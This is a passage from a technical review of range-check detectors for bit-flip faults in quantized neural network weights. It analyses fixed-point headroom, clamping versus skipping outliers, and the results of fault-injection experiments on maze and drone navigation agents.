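With the 10% margin, the bounds are ±139.7, but the format can only represent values from −128 to 127. No combination of bit flips can push a weight outside the bounds, so the range check can't detect any of them.

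In the layer from −0.6 to 0.6, the weight 0.05 becomes 11 and 0.4 becomes 85. All eight flips of each weight stay within the bounds:

| Value of flipped bit | 11 becomes | 85 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| −128 (sign) | −117 | −43 |
| 64 | 75 | 21 |
| 32 | 43 | 117 |
| 16 | 27 | 69 |
| 8 | 3 | 93 |
| 4 | 15 | 81 |
| 2 | 9 | 87 |
| 1 | 10 | 84 |

In the first entry, the flip changes 0.05 to about −0.55. This is a serious error for a single weight, but no flip in this format can change a weight by more than 128 steps, or about 0.605. Guan and colleagues report that 8-bit weights were the most resilient to memory faults among the formats they tried.

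The check can sometimes catch sign flips here, because a layer's smallest and largest weights rarely have the same magnitude. Suppose they are −90 and 127. The lower bound is then −99, and the detector can flag values from −128 to −100. A sign flip moves a weight into this range only if the weight was between 0 and 28, so in this layer small positive weights are more likely than large ones to become outliers. Once the smallest weight reaches about −117, the detector can no longer flag any negative value, since 1.1 × 117 is more than 128.

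The range check improved results in the 8-bit maze networks of Wan and colleagues, so their format must have been able to represent values beyond the range of the weights on at least one side. A designer who copies the method but fits the scale to the largest weight may get a detector that never raises an alarm.

A fault in the layer's scale factor distorts every weight in the layer at once, as Bacellar and colleagues point out. Such a fault is unlikely because the scale takes up few bits. In a layer with 10,000 8-bit weights and one 32-bit scale, about one flip in 2,500 would hit the scale. A detector that compares the stored integers with bounds of ±139.7 would miss this fault, because the integers haven't changed. Checking the scale against a recorded value would take one comparison per layer.

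### How headroom determines the number of detectable bits

The fixed-point examples follow a general rule. Let B be the widened bound, the same on both sides, and let F be the limit of the format, which is 16 in Q(1,4,11). If F is at least twice B, the number of bits whose flip always produces an outlier is

N = 1 + ⌊log₂(F/B)⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. The 1 stands for the sign bit. The other term counts the bits below the sign whose value is greater than B (or equal to it). In every clean weight, these bits repeat the sign, so flipping one always moves the weight away from zero and past the bound. For the example layer, F/B is 16/0.66 ≈ 24.2, which lies between 2⁴ and 2⁵, so N = 5. Each doubling of the format's range adds one detectable bit.

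If F/B is between 1 and 2, no bit is certain to produce an outlier, although some flips in some weights will. If F/B is below 1, the check can't flag anything.

Having more bits whose flips the check can detect doesn't make a format safer. The next table compares five formats for the layer whose weights range from −0.6 to 0.6. The last two columns give the expected squared error of a small weight such as 0.05, divided by the bit error rate p, for small p. The last column includes only the flips that the check misses.

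| Format | F/B | Bits always detected | Squared error from all flips | Squared error from missed flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q(1,10,5) | 1,552 | 11 | 1,398,000 | 0.33 |
| Q(1,7,8) | 194 | 8 | 21,800 | 0.33 |
| Q(1,4,11) | 24 | 5 | 341 | 0.33 |
| Q(1,1,14) | 3.0 | 2 | 5.3 | 0.33 |
| 8-bit integer, fully scaled | 0.92 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The check removes almost all the extra error that comes with a wide format. The remaining error is about the same in every row, because flips in the fraction bits pass the check regardless of the headroom. A fully scaled 8-bit format gets nearly the same result without a check. This suggests that range checks are most useful when the designer can't choose a tight format, for instance because the chip supports only one fixed-point layout for all layers.

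Li and colleagues measured a large effect of this kind in image classifiers. They compared two 32-bit formats. The first has 21 bits for the larger part of the number and 10 for the finer part, and the second has 5 and 26. The silent data corruption rate was 260 times higher with the first format. They call both formats floating point in their summary, but the bit counts match the fixed-point types in their list of formats. If they are fixed point, the rule gives 22 detectable bits for the first format and 6 for the second in a layer with bounds of ±0.66.

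A designer can create headroom in an 8-bit format by choosing a larger scale factor. If the largest weight is stored as 58 instead of 127, the bounds are ±63.8, F/B is just over 2, and the check detects every flip of the sign bit and the 64 bit. But each step is then 2.2 times as large, so the device stores all its weights less precisely, even when there is no fault.

Guan and colleagues retrained 8-bit networks so that seven of every eight neighbouring weights stayed between −64 and 63, which frees one bit in each of the seven. The retraining lowered VGG16's accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. They used the seven free bits to store an error-correcting code that can repair any single flip in the 64-bit block. A range check on the same seven weights would detect flips only in the sign bit and the bit worth 64, and it couldn't restore the original value. The code is the better use of the free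 bits if the designer can retrain the network and the chip has error-correction circuits.

Headroom also matters when a fault corrupts a whole weight, as in the memory bursts that Ko and colleagues describe. If a burst replaces a Q(1,4,11) weight with sixteen random bits, the new value is equally likely to be anywhere from −16 to 16. Only 4% of these values fall between −0.66 and 0.66, so the check catches the other 96%. In bfloat16, the check misses about 49% of these faults because that share of bit patterns represents numbers between −0.66 and 0.66, most of them extremely close to zero. In a fully scaled 8-bit layer with equal bounds, it misses all of them.

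## What false alarms, missed faults and skipped operations cost

A range check can make three kinds of error. It can flag a weight that no fault has changed (a false alarm), flag a real fault that would not have made the output worse (a benign alarm), or miss a harmful flip because the weight stays inside its interval (a missed fault).

Whether a flip is harmful depends on the network's output, so the same flip may matter for one camera frame and not for the next. A harmless flip that passes the check isn't a detector error. Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *LM-Fix*, call such flips in language models "silent safe bit-flips". Those that escaped their detector, which isn't a range check, made no meaningful difference to how well the model predicted text.

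Papers use these terms differently. The 2022 drone paper uses "false alarm" for any alarm. Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, put range checks on activations and count a false positive when a value is out of bounds but the classifier still gives the right label. They injected a fault into every one of those runs, so their false positives are benign alarms, not false alarms. The detector didn't go off on healthy hardware in their tests.

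### Fixed weights and the margin

If the weights stay fixed, a range check can't raise a false alarm, with or without a margin, because the recorded range contains every clean weight. This assumes that the bounds are intact, that the check accepts a weight equal to a bound, and that any margin is calculated with the corrected formula.

Other detectors don't have this guarantee. Ma and Bloom (2026), in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, train a network so that each row of weights nearly follows a combination of 32 fixed wave patterns. Their detector flags rows that contain a sharp departure from the pattern and replaces the suspicious weights with reconstructed ones. Clean rows follow the pattern only approximately, and the detector flagged 9.1% of them at the chosen setting. Replacing weights in those rows raised the prediction error of undamaged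 networks by 0.5%. At the most sensitive setting, the detector flagged 24.7% of clean rows and raised the error by 23.9%.

For fixed weights, the margin has no false alarms to prevent, and it lets more faults through. In the Q(1,4,11) layer with weights from −0.6 to 0.6, a detector without a margin would catch a flip of the ½ bit in any weight whose absolute value is between 0.10 and 0.5, because the flip takes it past 0.6. With bounds of ±0.66, the detector catches this flip only when the absolute value is between 0.16 and 0.5. Above 0.5, the flip moves the weight towards zero, so the detector misses it with or without a margin. For example, the margin lets through a flip from 0.13 to 0.63, which is an error of 0.5, whereas skipping the weight would have left an error of only 0.13.

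How often this matters depends on how many weights lie between 0.10 and 0.16 in magnitude. If the weights follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 21% of them do. A detector that compares only sign and integer bits already misses all these flips, so the margin doesn't make it miss any more in this layer.

### When weights change after the setup

A margin is useful if clean weights can move after the device records the range. In the 2021 drone experiments, Wan and colleagues trained the network offline, then fine-tuned its last two layers online. The 2022 drones also fine-tuned their networks online. Neither paper reports how far the weights moved or whether any still changed after the setup.

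If fine-tuning continues and the largest weight in the example layer grows by 0.002 per episode, it rises from 0.6 to the bound of 0.66 after 30 episodes and reaches 0.662 after 31. The detector then raises a false alarm on every frame. Skipping the weight removes 0.662 from the sum of a unit with an input of 1, while clamping it removes only 0.002. Drift is therefore a much more serious problem for a design that skips, because the weights that drift past a bound are the largest in the layer.

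A wider margin postpones this problem, but recording the range again after each update removes it. The new range could include a fault, so the device can compare it with the old one. If the maximum jumps from 0.6 to 8.05 in one small training step, the likely cause is a bit flip. Layers that are no longer being trained don't need a margin, which in the 2021 drone network would be every layer except the last two.

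Averaging between drones can also move a weight past a bound. If one of four drones records a largest weight of 0.6 and the other three have 0.72 in the same place, the server's equal average is 0.69, which the first drone would flag. A gap this large would be unusual because the copies are nearly identical by the end of training. Recording the range after the last averaging step avoids the problem.

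In most formats, a margin much smaller than 10% is enough to allow for rounding. Converting a weight to Q(1,4,11) changes it by at most 1/4096, while the margin in the example layer is 0.06, about 250 times as much. Converting 0.6 from 32-bit floating point to bfloat16 gives 0.6015625, which a check without a margin would flag, but a 1% margin would be enough for any such conversion.

In a very coarse format, even a 10% margin can be too small. With three fraction bits, the smallest step is ⅛. If the largest weight is 0.45 before conversion, the upper bound is 0.495, but the weight rounds up to 0.5 and the detector flags it. A designer can avoid all these cases by reading the range from the converted weights, as the device stores them.

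### Faults in the stored bounds

A flip in a bound can cause false alarms or hide faults, depending on which way the bound moves. These are the results for the upper bound of 0.66 in Q(1,4,11):

| Flipped bit of the bound | New bound | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | −15.34 | The detector flags every clean weight |
| 8, 4, 2 or 1 | 8.66, 4.66, 2.66 or 1.66 | The detector misses more large positive values |
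| ½ | 0.16 | The detector flags clean weights above 0.16 |
| ⅛ | 0.535 | The detector flags clean weights above 0.535 |
| Any other | 0.629 to 0.91 | No false alarms; the detector may miss slightly more or fewer faults |

If the device skips every weight in the layer, each unit outputs a constant that depends only on its bias. A raised bound is less disruptive but harder to notice, because it causes no errors until a weight also fails. The margin helps a little, since it absorbs small decreases in the bound, such as from 0.66 to 0.629.

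If the 160 bits of bounds for the 2022 drone network are stored in the same unreliable memory as the weights, the chance that at least one is wrong is 15% at a BER of 0.001 and 80% at 0.01. Storing three copies and taking a majority vote on each bit reduces these chances to about 0.05% and 5%. Ma and Bloom had the same worry about their wave patterns, so they chose ones that the device can recompute from a formula instead of storing.

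The shortcut that tests whether the leading bits are equal needs no stored bounds, which is a real advantage at high error rates.

### No action, clamping and skipping

Once the detector finds an outlier, the device can use the value anyway, clamp it to the nearest bound, or skip it. The table gives the error each response leaves in a unit's sum when the input is 1 and the bounds are ±0.66.

| True weight | Value after the flip | No action | Clamping | Skipping |
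|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8.05 | 8 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | −15.95 | 16 | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | −15.5 | 16 | 1.16 | 0.5 |

For a positive weight w that the flip pushes above the upper bound B, clamping leaves an error of B − w and skipping leaves w. The two are equal when

B − w = w, so w = B/2.

In this layer, clamping is better for weights larger than 0.33 and skipping is better for smaller ones. But if the flip sends the weight past the opposite bound, skipping is always better, because it leaves an error of w while clamping leaves B + w. In two's complement, the only single flip that does this is a flip of the sign bit.

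The device doesn't know which kind of flip occurred. A weight near 0.4 has six detectable flips, of which five push it up and one sends it to the other side. Clamping then leaves an average error of

[5(B − w) + (B + w)] / 6 = B − 2w/3,

which equals w when w = 3B/5, or about 0.40. Clamping is therefore the better choice only for the few weights above that size.

In the fourth row of the table, skipping does more harm than the fault. The flip changes the weight by 0.25, but removing the weight changes the sum by 0.5. This can happen only to weights above half the bound. Clamping never does more harm than the fault, because the true weight lies inside the interval and moving an outlier to the nearest bound always brings it closer to the true value. However, clamping can leave an error of up to 1.26, while skipping never leaves one larger than 0.6, the layer's largest weight.

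These differences favour skipping when nearly all weights are small, as in the image classifiers that Guan and colleagues examined. If the example layer had such weights, skipping would leave an error below about 0.15 for nearly all flagged weights, while clamping would leave an error above 0.5. Some designs still clamp. *PyGFI* (2022), a study of networks that process graphs, for example, limits weights to the range measured on an error-free model.

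Activations differ from weights because a large activation may be the signal that the next layer depends on. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (2020) reports that setting out-of-range activations to zero in the image classifier VGG16 gave wrong results for three of five inputs, so its design clamps them instead. Five inputs is a very small sample, and Geissler and colleagues later had more success with zeroing than with clamping.

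In 8-bit networks that use their whole range, few faulty values fall outside it, so neither response can correct much. Ma and Bloom clamped values in such networks to recorded ranges, which on average removed only about 2% of the extra error that the faults caused.

A device could sometimes do better than either response by restoring the original weight. In the example layer, the five leading bits of every clean weight are equal, so if one or two of them flip, setting all five to the majority value undoes the error. This turns 8.05 back into exactly 0.05. The unused range of the format acts as a repetition code that needs no extra bits. The method can't repair a flip in the ½ bit, and it works only if all the layer's weights lie between −1 and 1. Wan and colleagues don't consider this option. Geissler and colleagues describe a looser version for floating-point activations, called Backflip,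 which estimates the original value from how far out of range the wrong one is.

### How many weights the device skips

If a weight has five detectable bits and each flips independently with probability p, the chance that the device skips it is

1 − (1 − p)⁵.

This gives 0.5% at a BER of 0.001 and 4.9% at 0.01, or about 5,000 and 49,000 weights in a million-weight network. A BER of 0.01 is the highest that Wan and colleagues test for low-voltage memory. At the error rates of conventional systems, the device would almost never skip anything.

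If a unit has many inputs, its weights and inputs are independent, and the weights follow the same bell curve as before, the individual errors in its sum partly cancel. Under these assumptions, the next table gives the typical error in the sum as a multiple of the correct sum's typical size, counting both detected and missed flips.

| BER | Weights skipped | No action | Clamping | Skipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
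| 0.0001 | 0.05% | 1.8 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 0.001 | 0.5% | 5.8 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| 0.01 | 4.9% | 18 | 1.5 | 0.60 |

These figures are rough because training makes weights and inputs depend on each other, and because a wrong sum doesn't necessarily change the network's decision. But the order of the three responses is clear, and so is the reason skipping stops working well at a BER of 0.01.

Missed faults account for about 85% of the total squared error. Removing 4.9% of the weights would by itself cause an error of 0.22 times the typical sum, the square root of the share removed. The flips in the fraction bits, which pass the check, cause an error of about 0.55 times that sum, and errors of this kind add as squares. Dropping the margin would reduce the total squared error by about 13%, because the detector would then catch more of the flips worth ½.

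A detector that checks bits instead of values trades off missed faults and false alarms differently. *Robustness of Neural Networks against Storage Media Errors* (2017) proposes "weight nulling", which uses one of a weight's 16 bits as a parity bit to make the number of 1s even. If the device reads a weight with an odd number of 1s, it sets that weight to zero. This catches any single flip, including those in the fraction bits, but at a BER of 0.01 it zeroes 13.8% of the weights. Many of these flips would have been harmless, since the check zeroes a weight even when a flip changes it by only 1/2048.

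Parity also misses every double flip. At a BER of 0.01, about 1% of 16-bit weights have exactly two wrong bits, and under the table's assumptions these weights leave an error about six times the size of the typical sum. The range check does far better at that rate because most harmful double flips produce an outlier. At a BER of 10⁻⁵, double flips are so rare that parity does better.

### Losing a large weight

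Skipping 4.9% of the weights should do more damage than pruning the same number to shrink the network. Pruning usually deletes the smallest weights and then retrains the network to compensate, whereas skipping takes weights nearly at random and leaves no chance to retrain.

Removing even a few weights without retraining can reduce a network's accuracy. *RADAR* (2021) defends image classifiers against an attacker who flips chosen bits. When it detects a flip in a group of weights, it sets the whole group to zero. Ten flips reduced ResNet-20's accuracy from 90.15% to 18.01%. Zeroing the affected groups raised it to about 81% with groups of eight weights, but only to about 61% with groups of 32. With groups of eight, the defence removed at most 80 weights, yet accuracy stayed about nine points below normal. Some of this loss may come from flips that the detector missed, and the attacker, unlike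 random faults, targeted damaging locations. Still, accuracy recovered less with larger groups, which is a good reason to skip only the flagged weight and not the weights around it.

*SANAI* (2026) found a similar concentration in another classifier, ResNet-18. When it scored each weight by the damage an attack on it could do, the top 1% of weights accounted for most of the damage. The score measures the harm from flipping a weight, not removing it, so it is only indirect evidence about skipped operations. But it suggests that an average over random weights can hide the effect of losing an important one.

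The size of the skipped weights is part of the explanation. Skipping a weight of 0.6 removes twelve times as much from the sum as skipping one of 0.05, and the squared error is 144 times as large. The device also skips large weights more often, because more of their possible bit flips are detectable. The largest weights in the example layer have seven detectable flips, so at a BER of 0.01 each has a 6.8% chance of being skipped. If a network depends on ten such weights, about half of devices at this error rate would skip at least one of them.

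A rare large weight also weakens the check for every other weight in its layer. Suppose all the weights in a layer lie between −0.1 and 0.1 except one at 0.6. That weight raises the bound from 0.11 to 0.66, which reduces the detectable bits from eight to five and makes the squared error from missed flips 64 times as large. A designer could store this weight separately, with a spare copy, and give the rest of the layer a tight interval. Language models would be an obvious place to try this because they contain some unusually large and important weights.

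### Restoring a weight from a clean copy

Restoring the original value leaves no error, but the device needs an uncorrupted copy and time to read it. Keeping a second copy in memory doubles the storage for the weights. Many devices load the weights from permanent storage at start-up and could read them again from there. Others would have to download them.

Keeping copies of selected weights takes less memory. *BitFlipScope* (2025), a study of bit flips in language models, describes an earlier defence that monitors certain neurons and restores their weights from secure, clean copies after an attack. For a network with a million 16-bit weights, copying the largest 1% would take 160,000 bits for the values and 200,000 for their positions, adding about 2.3% to the memory. The device could restore these weights and skip the rest.

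Tahmasivand and colleagues rebuild damaged weights without keeping copies. During setup, they feed known inputs through each layer and store the outputs. After an alarm, the system clears its cache, in case the error is only there, and then looks for the layer, rows and columns whose outputs no longer match. It then solves a set of linear equations for the original weights, using whole-number arithmetic to avoid rounding errors. The stored data take 1.9% to 5% of the model's memory, and they report repairs more than 100 times faster than reloading the whole model. The method can repair up to 50 weights per layer. In a layer with a million 16-bit weights, a BER of about 3 × 10⁻⁶ would damage about that many, so the method suits rare faults but not the frequent ones in low-voltage memory.

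The delay is acceptable if the device can wait or work safely in the meantime. A language model can wait. The system of Tahmasivand and colleagues checks the model before releasing each answer and reruns the prompt after a repair. A moving vehicle may not be able to wait. Geissler and colleagues assume that, when a fault produces an infinite or undefined value, the system can repeat the calculation in time or fall back on something else, such as another classifier or an emergency stop.

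A drone could skip the flagged weight immediately and restore it in the background. Wan and colleagues found that flips affecting only one step had a negligible effect on success in the maze. Later actions can correct one bad decision, so a few frames without a small weight should also do little harm, though a fault just before an obstacle leaves less room for correction.

How often the device has to restore its weights depends on how fast flips build up. Ma and Bloom use a rate of about 10⁻⁶ flips per bit per day for low Earth orbit. At that rate, a memory would take nearly three years to reach a BER of 0.001, and a monthly reload would keep the BER near 3 × 10⁻⁵. At the altitude of airliners, 10,000 hours of flight produce a BER of only 4 × 10⁻⁷. They estimate that inside a reactor core a tenth of the bits would flip every second, too fast for any reload to correct. They offer these conversions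 as illustrations, since real rates vary with the chip.

A restored weight can also fail again immediately if its bit is stuck or the supply voltage is still too low. During training, the system in the 2022 paper tests for this by copying the server's checkpoint to the affected drone. It treats the fault as transient if the reward returns to normal after a set number of episodes. During inference, a second alarm from the same weight right after a restore would indicate a persistent fault, and the device could then stop reloading the weight and keep skipping it.

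## Evidence from simulated navigation

Wan and colleagues first tested the range check in two simulations, a small grid maze and a drone that flies indoors. They used a single agent for each task in their 2021 paper and groups of agents that learn together in their 2022 paper. The check improved performance in all four tests. It is harder to judge how much it helped, because the papers give only one headline figure for each gain and the maze network limited what the check could do.

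### The maze and the drone

The maze is a 10 × 10 grid with a start, a goal and obstacles. At each step the agent moves up, down, left or right. It earns 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for hitting an obstacle and 0 for any other move. Its success rate is the share of attempts that end at the goal. The agents use Q-learning: they estimate the long-run reward of each action and take the one with the highest estimate. Some agents look up these estimates in a table, and others compute them with a neural network. Both kinds store their values as 8-bit numbers.

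These agents are tiny. Wan and colleagues equate a bit error rate of 1% with 32 flipped bits, which implies about 3,200 bits in total. That is 400 eight-bit numbers, which matches the size of the table (100 cells times four actions). They use the same bit-flip counts for the neural network, so it probably has about 400 weights too.

The drone flies in PEDRA, a simulator built on the Unreal game engine. It has no destination and flies until it hits something, choosing one of 25 actions after each image from its front camera. Its score is the average distance it covers before a collision. The diagram of its network shows a layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 units, which has about a million weights. At 16 bits per weight, even the lowest BER in the inference tests, 10⁻⁵, flips more than 160 bits in that layer.

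Wan and colleagues ran each maze setting 1,000 times and each drone setting 100 times. They found similar patterns in mazes with few, some and many obstacles and in both indoor flying environments.

### What the flips did without protection

In the drone network, flips in the camera image did the least harm and flips in weights did the most, with transient flips in activations in between. Weight flips may have done more harm than activation flips because weights are reused, and also because the flipped weights stayed wrong for the whole flight. When Wan and colleagues made activation faults permanent, the drone could no longer do the task at all. A detector that checks only weights gives no protection against permanent activation faults.

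The last fully connected layer is strikingly fragile for its size. By the labels in the diagram, it has 1,024 × 25 = 25,600 weights, against about a million in the layer before it. When Wan and colleagues injected flips into one layer at a time, the last layer therefore received about one flip for every 41 in the previous layer at the same BER, yet its flips did more damage. This makes a good case for protecting the last layer with a method that restores its exact weights. Keeping three copies of the layer would add less than 5% to the memory for the weights.

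The number format also affected resilience to bit flips. Q(1,4,11), Q(1,7,8) and Q(1,10,5) gave the same flight quality without faults, but Q(1,4,11), which has the narrowest range, withstood flips best. In their conference talk, Wan and colleagues also tested single bit positions in Q(1,4,11) and found that only the sign bit and the high-order integer bits were vulnerable. That result supports their choice to leave the fraction bits out of the comparison.

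The effects of permanent faults in the maze network depended heavily on whether bits were stuck at 0 or 1. The next table gives success rates from Wan and colleagues for agents that trained with stuck bits throughout. The number of wrong bits is estimated from the network's share of 0 bits, 87.77%.

| Stuck bits (BER) | Wrong bits if stuck at 0 | Success if stuck at 0 | Wrong bits if stuck at 1 | Success if stuck at 1 |
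|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (0.1%) | 0.4 | 98% | 2.6 | 57% |
| 6 (0.2%) | 0.7 | 99% | 5.3 | 39% |
| 10 (0.3%) | 1.2 | 97% | 8.8 | 18% |
| 19 (0.6%) | 2.3 | 99% | 16.7 | 0.1% |
| 32 (1.0%) | 3.9 | 51% | 28.1 | 0% |

Much of the gap between bits stuck at 0 and bits stuck at 1 comes from the number of wrong bits. With about four wrong bits stuck at 0, the agents succeeded 51% of the time, which lies between the rates for three and five wrong bits stuck at 1. The count doesn't explain the whole gap, because two wrong bits stuck at 0 did no visible harm, while three stuck at 1 lowered the success rate by about 40 percentage points. Wan and colleagues' explanation is that a bit stuck at 1 tends to make a weight larger, and large weights have more influence on the output.

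The drone showed the same pattern when the faults were present during its online training. It flew 116 metres with bits stuck at 0 and 28 metres with bits stuck at 1, compared with about 130 metres after mild transient faults.

### Gains from the range check

Wan and colleagues report that with the range check on, the success rate in the maze doubled and the drone flew 39% farther. They estimate that the check added less than 3% to the running time.

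The paper tests bit error rates from 0 to 1% in the maze and from 0 to 10% in the drone simulator, but it doesn't say which rate produced either gain. Elsewhere it describes an improvement of "up to" two times, so the figures are probably the best cases.

Judging by the ratios, both gains came from error rates at which an unprotected agent was already doing badly. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so it can only double if faults have already reduced it to 50% or less. If the protected drone flew no farther than a fault-free one, the unprotected drone managed at most 72% of its normal distance.

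However, a ratio doesn't show how close the protected agent came to normal performance. A rise from 25% to 50% doubles the success rate, as does a rise from 48% to 96%, but only the second agent would be useful. A full recovery is very unlikely at the top of the drone's range, a BER of 10%, because with five detectable bits per weight the device would skip about 41% of all weights, and flips in the fraction bits would corrupt most of the others.

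Chance is too small a factor to explain the maze results, but it could account for much of the drone's measured gain. Wan and colleagues write that 1,000 repeats of the maze test give a margin of error of 1% at 95% confidence. If each repeat is one attempt, this is true only for success rates near 0 or 100%. At 50% the margin is about 3 percentage points, which is still far too small to explain a doubling. They don't report how much the drone's flight distances varied. If collisions are equally likely on every metre of flight, the standard deviation of the distances is about equal to their mean. With 100 flights in each condition, the 95% confidence interval for a measured gain of 39% would then run from about 5% to 83%.

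During training, when the range check can't yet be used, the 2021 method responds to a sudden fall in reward by making the agent take more random actions, so that it can find its way out of bad habits. The rate of random actions rises by

α × min(f(r), f(r)·f(t)),

where f(r) is the fall in reward as a share of the maximum, f(t) grows with the time at which the fault occurs, and α is 0.4 for the neural network. If the reward falls by half late in training, the agent takes random actions 20 percentage points more often. At a BER of 1%, this raised the network's final success rate from 58% to 69% when the flips came in the last hundred episodes, and from 81% to 95% when they came two hundred episodes earlier.

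### What the check could catch in the maze

In a histogram from Wan and colleagues, the maze network's weights run from −3.75 to 4.0625. Storing 4.0625 in ordinary 8-bit fixed point takes one sign bit, three integer bits to reach 4, and four fraction bits for the last 1/16. The format must therefore be Q(1,3,4), which covers −8 to just under 8.

The headroom is therefore less than a factor of two. If the largest and smallest weights belong to the same layer, the 10% margin gives that layer the interval (−4.125, 4.46875). The 2021 detector compares only the sign and integer bits, so it rounds the bounds down to −5 and 4 and accepts everything from −5 to just under 5. The table shows how this detector handles bit flips in four weights, with outliers in bold.

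| Value of flipped bit | 0 becomes | 0.5 becomes | −0.5 becomes | 2 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8 (sign) | **−8** | **−7.5** | **7.5** | **−6** |
| 4 | 4 | 4.5 | −4.5 | **6** |
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 3 |

The detector misses every flip in the fraction bits of these weights. For any weight between −1 and 1, it catches only the sign flip, one of the eight possible flips. At a bit error rate of 1%, about four of the 32 flips hit a sign bit, and about four others change a weight by 4, roughly the size of the largest weight in the network. If most weights are close to zero, as Wan and colleagues report, the detector misses nearly all of these larger changes.

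The margin makes this worse. Without it, the lower bound of −3.75 would round down to −4, and the detector would catch the flip from −0.5 to −4.5. Because of the margin, the detector misses this flip in every weight between −1 and 0.

For a weight of zero, catching the sign flip removes 64 of the 85.3 units of expected squared error, or 75%, which halves the typical error. This was plausibly enough to double the success rate. But a designer could get the same reduction without a detector by using Q(1,2,5), which covers −4 to 3.97. This format would fit the maze network if the designer trimmed the few weights above 3.97 by at most 0.1. Its expected squared error is 21.3 units, the same as Q(1,3,4) has after the check, and its steps are half as large. Wan and colleagues compared formats in the drone network, but they didn't compare the range check with a tighter format.

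These figures apply if one layer contains both extremes, but Wan and colleagues don't describe the layers of the maze network. The detector would catch more bit flips in a layer with smaller weights.

### Twelve agents and four drones

In the 2022 maze task, Wan and colleagues trained 12 agents in 12 different mazes. Each agent sees only the four cells around it, and each cell is an obstacle, a goal or free, so there are 3⁴ = 81 possible views. After every episode, agent i receives from the server

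α·θᵢ + β·(sum of the other agents' weights),

where θᵢ stands for its own weights and β = (1 − α)/(n − 1) for n agents. As training goes on, α and β both approach 1/n, which turns the result into a plain average.

Sharing weights through a server protects the group from a fault in one agent but not from a fault in the server. Slides by Wan and colleagues give success rates for flips at a bit error rate of 2% near the end of training. The average success rate was 92% when the flips hit agents and 57% when they hit the server. An agent that trained alone reached 40%. A fault in the server reaches every agent at once, whereas averaging the weights dilutes a fault in one agent. With 12 agents and equal weighting, an error of 8 in one agent's weight becomes an error of 0.67 in every agent's.

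This dilution could cause a range check to miss errors. An error of 8 is usually easy to detect, but one of 0.67 may well leave the weight inside the interval. If the fault happens just before the last exchange, the smaller error also enters the supposedly clean weights from which each agent records its range. A drone could avoid this by checking its weights before it sends them. Wan and colleagues use rewards to detect faults instead. If one agent's reward falls by more than 25% for a set number of episodes, the system attributes the fault to that agent. If this happens to more than half of the agents, it attributes the fault to the server. Restoring the weights from a checkpoint then kept success above 96% in the maze and the average flight above 712 metres in the drone task.

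The drone task used four drones in PEDRA, and the range check again protected inference. The check increased the average success rate in the maze by a factor of 3.3 and the drones' average flight distance by a factor of 1.4. Since a success rate can't exceed 100%, the unprotected maze agents can't have succeeded more than about 30% of the time where the gain was 3.3-fold.

The larger ratio doesn't mean that the check works better for groups, because the same gain produces a larger ratio when the starting point is lower. An agent whose success rate rises from 10% to 33% improves by a factor of 3.3, yet it still fails more often than one that doubles its rate from 40% to 80%. The two papers also use different mazes and inputs. The drone gains, 39% and 1.4 times, are almost the same.

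### How extra hardware shortens a flight

Wan and colleagues put the running-time overhead of the 2022 check below 2.7%. They estimated far larger penalties for triple modular redundancy, which would reduce the safe flight distance by 9.3% on the AirSim simulator's standard drone and by 87.8% on the DJI Spark. These estimates come from a performance model that accounts for both the weight of a drone's computer and its role in making decisions.

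Krishnan, Wan and colleagues (2022), in *Roofline Model for UAVs*, set out the model. A drone that sees an obstacle at distance d must stop before it gets there. At speed v it first covers v·T while the computer takes T seconds to react, then v²/(2a) while it brakes with deceleration a. Setting the total equal to d and solving for v gives the highest safe speed:

v = a × (√(T² + 2d/a) − T).

A slower computer increases T, and a heavier one reduces a. On a drone that already reacts quickly, the second effect matters far more.

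A hypothetical drone can see 10 metres ahead, makes ten decisions per second and has rotors that can lift twice its weight. Its a is roughly the acceleration that the rotors can provide beyond what keeps it in the air. The table shows what happens as the drone carries more weight.

| Extra weight | Spare acceleration (m/s²) | Safe speed (m/s) | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 9.8 | 13.1 | – |
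| 10% | 8.0 | 11.9 | 9% |
| 50% | 3.3 | 7.8 | 41% |
| 95% | 0.25 | 2.2 | 83% |

The loss grows steeply because the rotors must first carry the added weight, and only the remaining thrust can slow the drone down. The same hardware can therefore have a small effect on one airframe and nearly ground another. The range check adds no weight, and a 2.7% longer reaction time in this example lowers the safe speed by only about 0.2%.

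*Roofline Model for UAVs* (2021), an earlier version of the same work, describes a similar case in which adding a second onboard computer to the AscTec Pelican, a research drone, lowers its safe speed by 33%. It suggests replacing the original computer, which is faster than the drone needs, with two that are a fifth as fast. Redundancy lowers the safe speed much less when the designer chooses the computer with redundancy in mind.

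Krishnan and colleagues compared the model with real flights and found errors between 5.1% and 9.5%, so the predicted 9.3% loss on the AirSim drone is about as large as the model's error. Some of that error may cancel in a comparison between two versions of one drone. The 87.8% loss is too large for this error to matter, but Wan and colleagues don't give the weight of the added hardware or explain how they calculated flight distance from speed.

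The comparison also leaves out error-correcting codes (ECC), which don't require a second computer, so the Spark's 87.8% doesn't help a designer choose between a range check and ECC.

### Gaps in the tests

All four tests of the detector compare it with no protection. Neither paper reports how many injected flips the detector caught, how many alarms it raised on clean weights, or how it performed with a margin other than 10%. Wan and colleagues also don't compare skipping outliers with clamping them, and clamping might have helped the agent more or less than skipping did. Without these results, it's impossible to separate the benefit of detecting a fault from the benefit of the response. A run with the detector on and no faults would have shown whether the check ever disrupted a fault-free network.

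Some of the gaps would have been easy to fill. The maze network has only 3,200 bits, so Wan and colleagues could have flipped each one in turn, recorded whether the detector raised an alarm, and measured the success rate with and without the check. That would have given exact rates for missed faults and benign alarms, at least for single flips.

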